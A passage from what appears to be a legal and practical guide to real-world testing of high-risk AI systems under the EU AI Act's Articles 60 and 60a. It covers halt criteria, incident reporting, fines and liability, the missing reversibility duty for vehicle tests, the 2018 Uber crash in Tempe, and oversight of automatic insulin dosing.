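1. a single EU-wide identification number for the test;
2. the names and contact details of the provider and the deployers;
3. a brief description of the system and its intended purpose;
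4. a summary of the main characteristics of the testing plan;
5. information on any suspension or termination of the test.

The heading of Annex IX still refers only to Annex III systems, although Article 60 now also covers medical devices and other products. A device manufacturer should probably register the same five items, because Article 60(4)(c) makes no exception for products.

Under Article 71(4), only the market surveillance authorities and the Commission can see these entries, unless the provider agrees to make them public. No test approved under Article 60 since August 2026 appears to have become publicly known, but because of this rule, that is only weak evidence of how many there are.

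If the company submits its plan on 1 March 2027 to an authority that may approve by silence, the timetable could look like this, leaving aside public holidays:

| Date in 2027 | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The company submits the plan, with the results of the baseline exercise with planted errors |
| 31 March | Last day for the authority to answer |
| 1 and 2 April | The company asks for written confirmation and registers the test |
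| 5 April | Two weeks of silent running begin, during which staff rehearse reversals |
| 19 April | Recruiters see the first marks, if the rehearsal succeeded |
| 16 July | The company checks error rates by group |
| 3 September | Last sensible date to notify the authority of an extension |
| 1 October | Recruiters see the last marks |
| 15 October | The last holds end |

Public holidays will use up the spare day or two in this schedule, so the company should either shorten the test slightly or expect to need an extension.

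An extension does not need the authority's agreement. Article 60 sets no notice period, but a month gives the authority time to react. A good explanation would be that the marks were hidden for three weeks while engineers corrected a fault. Wanting to keep a useful tool until the contract for the final product is ready would not justify an extension, because a test may last no longer than its objectives require.

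### What should halt the test

The people closest to the applications will usually notice a problem before the authority does. The plan should tell them what they may do about it, because a reviewer who has to guess whether a problem is serious enough will probably carry on. For the recruitment test, the following signs would be reasonable:

| Sign | Who acts | First step |
|---|---|---|
| The median reading time is below three minutes on two consecutive days | The employer's supervisor | Check a sample of decisions, and hide the marks if reviewers have stopped reading |
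| Reviewers catch fewer than ten of 20 planted errors in four weeks | Either supervisor | Hide the marks |
| Staff do not complete a reversal within two working days | The employer's supervisor | Hide the marks and extend all current holds |
| Error rates differ between groups by more than the plan allows | The company's supervisor | Hide the marks until the company has corrected the system and run it silently again |
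| The same unexplained error appears twice in a day | Any reviewer | Pause the marks until a supervisor has looked |
| Someone suspects a serious incident | Anyone on either side | Pause the marks and call both supervisors |

Hiding the marks protects only the applicants whom recruiters have not yet assessed. Rejections already on hold still become final as each hold expires, unless someone extends it. The halt procedure therefore has to include both hiding the marks and extending the holds.

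**Serious incidents** trigger legal duties. Under Article 3(49), they include death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. In a recruitment test, only the last is likely. Misreading a single CV is unlikely to qualify, but marking applicants down because of their sex or ethnic origin probably would.

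Article 73 requires the provider to report an incident as soon as it has established that the system caused it or probably did, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a disruption of critical infrastructure. If the AI Office supervises the system, the EU's amending regulation directs reports to the Office. Article 60(7) still names the national authority, so the provider should send the report to both.

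The provider's duty to limit the harm immediately can conflict with Article 73(6). Until the provider has informed the authorities, that provision forbids it to alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. An engineer who retrains a discriminatory system overnight might destroy the evidence. Hiding the marks avoids the conflict because it stops the harm without changing the system. The company should save a copy of the faulty version before it corrects anything.

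If the provider ends the test, it may only need to close the employer's account to recall software that runs on its own servers. If the employer has installed a copy, someone has to remove it. Recalling the system does not reverse its outputs, so the company should use its log to find every mark that still affects an applicant.

### How the authority can intervene

An authority may learn of a problem from the provider's report, an unannounced inspection or a complaint, which anyone can submit under Article 85. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can also obtain documents about the test through the authority under the amended Article 77. The company should therefore write its plan and keep its logs knowing that specialists in discrimination law may read them.

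If the authority hears of a serious incident or has other grounds to believe that a test does not meet Articles 60 and 61, Article 76(3) lets it suspend or end the test, or require the provider and the deployer to change any aspect of it. The authority must give its reasons and explain how the provider can challenge the decision.

If oversight is weak, it will often be better for the authority to order a change than to suspend the test. If reviewers read too fast, the authority could require a fourth reviewer or have the company run the system silently until the catch rate improves. Having no way to reverse decisions is more urgent, because each wrong rejection is immediately final. The authority should suspend such a test before discussing improvements.

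The December 2025 draft would give similar powers to sandbox authorities, which could treat a breach of the sandbox plan as a sign that mitigation is impossible. The EDPS criticised the draft for using "suspension" and "termination" in ways inconsistent with the Act. A company can avoid this confusion in its own plan by using "suspend" only for a halt that may end, and by stating who can restart the test.

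### What follows from failing point (j) or (k)

Article 3(57) is better read as letting a test keep its exception if the company notices a lapse and repairs it quickly, but not if the company never had a working way to reverse outputs. On a strict reading, a single failed reversal would end the exception, and the test would count as putting the system into service. That is hard to reconcile with Article 76(3), because an authority's power to order changes to a test would make little sense if every lapse had already turned the test into an unlawful launch.

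Fines depend on who supervises the company. Article 99(4) provides for fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies). It lists the duties of providers under Article 16, deployers under Article 26, importers, distributors and several others. The 2026 amendment added only the duties in Article 25(2) and (4) to this list. Article 60 is not on it, so for most providers the penalty for failing to meet point (j) or (k) depends on national law.

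The AI Office, by contrast, can fine the providers it supervises at the Article 99(4) level even for infringements that are not on the list. Two companies could therefore face different penalties for the same mistake. If a small company with a turnover of €20 million built its recruitment system on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office could fine it up to €600,000. A competitor that used someone else's model would face whatever penalty the Member State has set.

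Authorities will probably be cautious about fining anyone for insufficiently "effective" oversight while no official text explains the word. Penalties need a clear legal basis, and a company could reasonably argue that it could not have known that a catch rate of 65% was too low. That defence would not help a company that had no reviewers at all or gave false answers. Article 99(5) allows fines of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for giving authorities incorrect or misleading information in reply to a request, so a company that invented a roster during an inspection could be fined more than one that had too few reviewers.

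From 2 December 2027, losing the exception has more serious consequences for tests of recruitment systems. Such a test may then amount to putting a high-risk system into service without the required conformity assessment. This would breach the provider's duties under Article 16, which are listed in Article 99(4).

Article 57(12) protects a provider in a sandbox from administrative fines if it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, but Article 60 offers no such protection to a provider testing outside a sandbox.

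**Liability for damage** remains in both cases, but an injured person must still meet the conditions of the ordinary liability rules. Discrimination law will often be the most useful basis for a rejected applicant's claim. In Germany, for example, an applicant who suffered discrimination can claim up to three months' salary even if she would have been rejected anyway. That claim is against the employer, so the agreement with the software company should settle who ultimately pays.

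A patient harmed by a diagnostic system during a test could seek compensation under the revised Product Liability Directive. The directive exempts manufacturers that prove they neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. A provider might claim this exemption because Article 3(57) of the AI Act treats a test as neither, but it does so only "within the meaning of this Regulation". A court applying the directive could well decide that a hospital using the system on patients had put it into service.

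### Ending the test and sharing the results

At the end of the test, the company must notify the authority of the "final outcomes", a term that Article 60 does not define. The authority could learn little about points (j) and (k) from accuracy figures alone, so the company should also report the catch rate, the false override rate, how many applicants asked for a reversal, how many reversals failed and the reason for any halt. It should send this report only after the last hold has ended, because a reversal on 14 October is part of the outcome.

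The authority does not have to publish any of this. In a sandbox, the authority must write an exit report on each project and publish an annual report or an abstract of it. Under the draft implementing act, it could also publish non-confidential findings from an exit report even if the participant did not want the whole report published. Tests outside sandboxes have no equivalent rules, so a second company may repeat a mistake the first has already made, and another group of applicants may suffer the consequences.

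Recital 141 justifies these tests on grounds of speed. Under the draft, a sandbox authority could take up to three months just to decide whether to admit a project. A start-up might avoid testing if competitors could read about its system's weaknesses.

This is a good reason to keep the system's design confidential, but a weak one for hiding how well people oversaw it. Readers would learn hardly anything about how the software works from a catch rate of 60%, or from a reversal that failed because staff forgot a second record. Authorities could publish such findings without naming the company, and providers could consent to making their registrations public. Even sandboxes do not guarantee that lessons reach the people who need them. Bundesnetzagentur's *AI regulatory sandboxes* describes a sandbox simulation that the agency ran with the Hessian digital ministry and the federal data protection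 commissioner, following two medical AI projects. In the final report, the Hessian Digital Ministry (2026) concluded that the project still needed to specify how insights should get back to authorities and policymakers.

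## Tests of vehicles, machinery and other products whose outputs act at once

The recruiters in the earlier example have ten working days to withdraw a rejection, but once a test car has steered into the next lane, nobody can take the command back. Article 60a, the separate route for tests of many such products, keeps point (j) on oversight but leaves out point (k) on reversing and disregarding outputs.

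### What Article 60a covers

Article 60a concerns high-risk systems in products under Section B of Annex I, which lists EU laws on road vehicles, tractors, railways, marine equipment and aviation, among others. Member States can adopt the necessary testing framework alone or with other countries, and must notify the Commission before implementing it. Under the European Union's amending regulation, each framework must:

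- include a mandatory testing plan, which the provider agrees with the competent authority;
- ensure compliance with Article 60(2), (3), (4)(d) to (j) and (5) to (9);
- include effective governance and accountability arrangements;
- ensure a high level of protection of health, safety and fundamental rights.

The second item leaves out points (a) to (c) and point (k) of Article 60(4). The agreed plan replaces points (a) and (b) and is stricter in one respect, because an authority's silence does not count as agreement. Without point (c), the test does not have to appear in the EU database.

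No provision expressly replaces point (k). If a carmaker and a taxi company test a self-driving car together, both must oversee the test, but neither has to show that anyone could reverse what the car does.

This matters most to people outside the car. Passengers can give the informed consent that point (i) requires, but a pedestrian who crosses in front of the car has not agreed to take part and probably does not count as a subject. She cannot withdraw either, so her safety depends on how well the provider controls the car.

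Machinery, such as industrial robots, moved from Section A to Section B because the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation might overlap. The Commission must now add AI-specific safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. The move came late in the negotiations. Parliament wanted to transfer all the laws in Section A, and in April 2026 the Council of the EU's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) still listed the transfer of machinery as one of several possible concessions. If machinery had stayed in Section A, a company testing a robot arm in a customer's factory would have had to meet point (k).

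### Why point (k) is missing

The Commission's proposal of November 2025 would have applied neither point (j) nor point (k) to these products. Tests would have followed a voluntary agreement between the Commission and interested Member States, and only paragraphs 2, 5 and 9 of Article 60 would have applied. Parliament's version was much the same. The Commission argued in its *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2026), a presentation to national officials, that Section B laws have their own governance frameworks, so Article 60's model of supervision could not apply in the same way.

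The Council's presidency was still analysing the legal basis in January, according to the Council of the EU's *Explanatory note* (2026), and rewrote the article in February. It called the voluntary agreement "legally questionable" and argued that the Act itself had to set the regime's essential elements (Council of the EU, *Explanatory note on the second Presidency compromise text*, 2026). The new text applied points (d) to (j). The Council therefore added the human oversight duty in point (j) to a text that had required neither oversight nor reversible outputs, but the presidency did not explain why it left out the reversibility duty.

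Nobody seems to have asked about the omission of point (k) from Article 60a. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collects comments from 21 governments, four of which addressed the article. Germany asked how it would interact with sectoral law, Portugal asked which authority would be responsible, Malta corrected a cross-reference and Spain had no objections. The Council's *Explanatory note on the third compromise text* (2026) does not mention point (k) either. The legal services of all three institutions had reviewed the article by 17 April, and it still referred to points (d) to (j).

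The reason therefore has to be inferred, and there are three plausible readings.

The omission may be deliberate. Nobody can reverse a steering command, so point (k) would have ruled out most tests of self-driving cars on public roads. A Council of the EU document on the Commission's proposal names the car industry among those that should benefit from wider real-world testing, and a condition that carmakers could not meet would have defeated that aim.

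This explains the result for cars, but the division between Sections A and B does not depend on whether an output can physically be reversed. Lifts are in Section A, so point (k) applies to an AI safety component in a lift, even if it acts as quickly as a car's brakes. Section B includes the law on aviation security, although an officer can easily disregard a scanner's warning about a suitcase. Legislators concerned with physical limits could have kept point (k) wherever reversal is possible.

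The lack of a reversibility requirement may also be a drafting mistake. Point (i), which every framework must apply, requires consent under Article 61, which includes informing participants how to request a reversal. Passengers would therefore be told how to request a reversal that the framework need not make possible.

The amendment has other gaps. Article 2(2) lists the few provisions that apply to Section B products and omits Article 76, yet a new sentence in Article 76 gives authorities powers over tests under Article 60a. In March the presidency proposed updating the definition of real-world testing for Article 60a, but the negotiators had dropped the change by April. Against this reading, the reference to points (d) to (j) stayed in the text from February to July, and Malta's correction of a single article number shows that at least one government was reading the cross-references closely.

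On the third reading, the "high level of protection" must fill the gap left by the omission. The Council's February text would have required frameworks and testing plans to minimise any risk of harm, an aim that Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* reported at the time. The April text replaced this duty with only a recital that Member States should take the risk into account. The final Act again contains a binding duty, this time to ensure a high level of protection. A framework that put no limit on the harm a wrong output can do would hardly fulfil that duty. But a court is unlikely to read all of point (k) into a general phrase when the legislators listed the neighbouring points and left this one out.

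The most likely explanation seems to be that the legislators accepted that some physical effects cannot be reversed, although no document confirms this. The third reading is the best guide for a Member State, because the duty to ensure a high level of protection applies whatever the legislators intended. A framework could keep point (k) for products such as baggage scanners and require other safeguards where reversal is impossible. Article 60a does not forbid additional conditions.

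### How far a car travels before anyone can act

At 50 km/h a car covers about 14 metres a second. If the overseer, a safety driver at the wheel, needs 2.5 seconds to notice that the system has missed an obstacle, decide to take over and press the brake, the car travels about 35 metres before it starts to slow down.

It then travels its braking distance, *v*²/(2*a*), where *v* is the speed and *a* the deceleration. With a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, realistic on a dry road, braking from 50 km/h takes another 14 metres.

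| Speed | Distance during a 2.5-second takeover | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 14 m | 2 m | 16 m |
| 30 km/h | 21 m | 5 m | 26 m |
| 50 km/h | 35 m | 14 m | 49 m |
| 80 km/h | 56 m | 35 m | 91 m |
| 130 km/h | 90 m | 93 m | 183 m |

If a pedestrian steps out 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the driver starts braking only five metres before reaching her, and the car hits her at about 39 km/h. At 30 km/h, the car would stop 14 metres short of her. Halving the time the driver needs to take over would also prevent the collision at 50 km/h, but a driver's attention may lapse at any moment, while an authority can check a speed limit before the test starts.

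The safety driver cannot review each output as a recruiter does, because the system corrects the steering and speed many times a second. The provider therefore has to do much of the oversight in advance, by limiting where and how fast the car may drive. During the test, the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. Afterwards, engineers study the logs for mistakes that happened to harm nobody. "Capacity" in point (j) has to include attention, because even a well-trained driver may not be alert enough after three hours with nothing to do.

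### The Uber crash in Arizona

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with one operator at the wheel killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in 2019.

The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 70 km/h. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the system stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. Its design also did not account for pedestrians who cross the road where there is no crossing.

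The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to hold back hard braking for one second because false alarms could cause dangerous braking. The company relied on the operator to step in. The warning sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at about 63 km/h. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving.

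The operator had been looking at her phone, which was streaming a television show, and looked up about a second before the impact. The board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The car travelled more than 100 metres in the 5.6 seconds between its sensors detecting Herzberg and the impact. Taking over in 2.5 seconds and braking to a stop from 70 km/h would have required about 77 metres, although in the dark the operator might not have seen Herzberg as early as the sensors did.

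The board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had assessed the risks inadequately, supervised its operators ineffectively and done too little about automation complacency, people's loss of vigilance when a system usually works. Cameras recorded the operators, but managers rarely checked the footage. Some months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one. The board also criticised Arizona for insufficient oversight of such tests.

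The operator was trained and authorised to brake. Under point (j), the weaknesses would have been her inattention and the lack of anyone effectively overseeing the test as a whole. The presence of a single overseer who can brake is therefore weak evidence that a test is effectively overseen.

Uber stopped testing on public roads and resumed in December 2018 with two people in the front of each car. It began monitoring the operators' attention live, removed the one-second delay and kept the factory-fitted emergency braking on. In 2019 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, published guidance on selecting, training and supervising test drivers.

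### What a framework could require instead of reversal

Takeover by a safety driver is the obvious starting point, but a framework should require evidence of how quickly drivers can take control. The provider could introduce faults on a closed track, such as a sudden pull to the left, and time each driver's response. The average time is a poor basis for the speed limit, because the slow reactions cause the crashes. If one takeover in 20 takes four seconds, a car at 50 km/h will travel about 56 metres in those cases before it starts to brake.

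A **safe stop** protects people when the overseer does not react or the system detects its own failure. Cutting the power is not always safe, because a car may stop on a level crossing, a robot arm may drop its load, and an aircraft has to land first. The testing plan should therefore define what counts as a safe state for the product and how the product reaches it.

**Limits on speed and area** work even if nobody is paying attention. A framework could restrict the first tests to daylight, dry roads and 20 km/h. Such tests show little about driving at 50 km/h in the rain, but the provider can relax the limits in steps as the evidence improves, just as the recruitment company moves from silent running to showing its marks.

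An **independent shutdown** has to work when the system under test has failed. An emergency brake that relies on the car's self-driving software will miss any pedestrian that software misses. In a factory, a light barrier wired directly to the robot's safety circuit can stop the arm when someone steps too close. Two braking systems in one car may interfere with each other, and unnecessary braking can cause a rear-end collision. These risks are a good reason to test the two systems together on a closed track first, but they don't justify leaving the car without a backup, as Uber did.

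Providers can also avoid much of the problem by having a person drive while the system runs without controlling the car. Engineers can then compare the system's steering commands with the driver's. They can find many errors this way without exposing anyone to them, but they cannot see what would have happened next if the commands had controlled the car. Testing a robot in a closed cage that nobody can enter while it moves offers similar protection.

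Article 60a(6) requires tests to comply with the sectoral law as well, but that law does not affect the application of the article "to the extent necessary to enable the testing". This wording will rarely exempt a manufacturer from a rule requiring an emergency stop, because a test can nearly always go ahead with the stop in place.

### Rules for test vehicles

European countries already regulate tests of self-driving vehicles. Since 2021, section 1i of Germany's Road Traffic Act has required a testing permit from the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt, the federal motor transport authority. The owner may use the vehicle only for testing, and someone must supervise it at all times. This is the driver if the driving function still needs one, and otherwise a supervisor on site. Either person must be reliable with regard to technical developments in motor traffic.

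Germany requires stricter supervision of autonomous vehicles during tests than in ordinary operation, when the supervisor of an approved vehicle may sit in a control room.

France also allows tests without a driver on board, if a person outside the vehicle is ready at any time to take control and bring it to safety. The Netherlands has had a law on tests with a remote driver since 2019. A remote overseer depends on the network. At 50 km/h, a vehicle travels about four metres further during a delay of 0.3 seconds. If the connection is lost, the overseer cannot take control, so the vehicle must be able to stop safely by itself.

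None of these regimes automatically counts as a framework under Article 60a. A German testing permit can last several years, whereas Article 60a limits testing to six months, with a possible extension of six more. Article 60a also requires informed consent, which a road traffic permit does not necessarily cover.

It is unclear whether countries must convert their existing regimes. A manufacturer could argue that they need not, because most of the AI Act does not apply to vehicles and Article 60a only adds another route. An authority could answer that Article 60a now sets the minimum conditions for any test of a high-risk system in a vehicle. The first view fits the EU's stated aim of making such tests possible, since the second would shorten many tests already lawful. A manufacturer should still ask the authority which regime applies.

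No Member State appears to have notified a framework by early December 2026. Article 60a does not require the Commission to publish notifications, so a framework may have been notified without this being publicly known.

### Automatic insulin doses

Tests of medical devices, which are still in Section A, must meet point (k) even when the device acts at once. Suppose a company tests a system that reads a patient's blood sugar every five minutes and tells a pump how much insulin to deliver. Nobody can remove the insulin once the pump has delivered it, and too much can cause a seizure, loss of consciousness or, in the worst case, death.

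However, people can counteract the dose with sugar. Suppose ten grams offset one unit of insulin in this patient. If the system wrongly delivers ten units, she needs 100 grams, the amount in roughly a litre of fruit juice, and she may be asleep. If the pump lets the system add no more than 0.1 units to her usual dose every five minutes, she can receive at most 1.2 extra units in an hour, which a small glass of juice would offset.

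The cap helps only if someone notices the surplus in time, because over an eight-hour night it could reach 9.6 units, almost as much as the single large error. The test therefore also needs an alarm that does not depend on the system under test, and someone who will wake up and respond. As with the car, the harm depends on how fast the system can act and how long people take to step in.

If point (k) is read to cover an output's effects, giving the patient sugar can count as a reversal if it corrects her blood sugar before she comes to harm. A strict authority could object that the insulin is still in her body and that she may need more sugar later. This objection is serious for large doses but weaker for capped ones, because a patient who is back in the normal range and under observation has suffered very little harm.

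The requirement that outputs can be "disregarded" is harder to satisfy, because the pump delivers each dose before anyone has considered it. The company could argue that the patient can disregard the system by switching back to her usual programme. But that only stops later doses, and point (k) covers every output, including the dose she has just received. It would be safer to display each planned dose for a few minutes so that the patient or a nurse can cancel it. At night a nurse would have to stay awake to do this, which is feasible in a hospital but hardly at home.

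A strict reading would therefore rule out testing fully automatic dosing at home under Article 60. That would be awkward, because automatic insulin systems are already on the market and manufacturers have tested them on patients under device law. An authority might reasonably accept a cap, an independent alarm and a manual override as sufficient, but the company should get that agreement in writing. It could first run the system silently, then have the patient confirm each dose, and only then test automatic doses in a hospital.

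The problem may disappear from the AI Act. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to Section B as part of a revision of device law. It told national officials that device law would have to be adapted, where necessary, to keep the same level of protection. In *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, the law firm Taylor Wessing expects the revision to settle how the two sets of rules fit together. The German testing association TÜV-Verband warned against taking medical devices out of the AI Act in a September 2026 press release, *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*. According to a Council of the EU progress report, Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027.

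If the move goes through and Article 60a stays as it is, point (k) will no longer apply to tests of insulin pumps or of software that advises a radiologist, even though a radiologist can easily disregard the software's advice.
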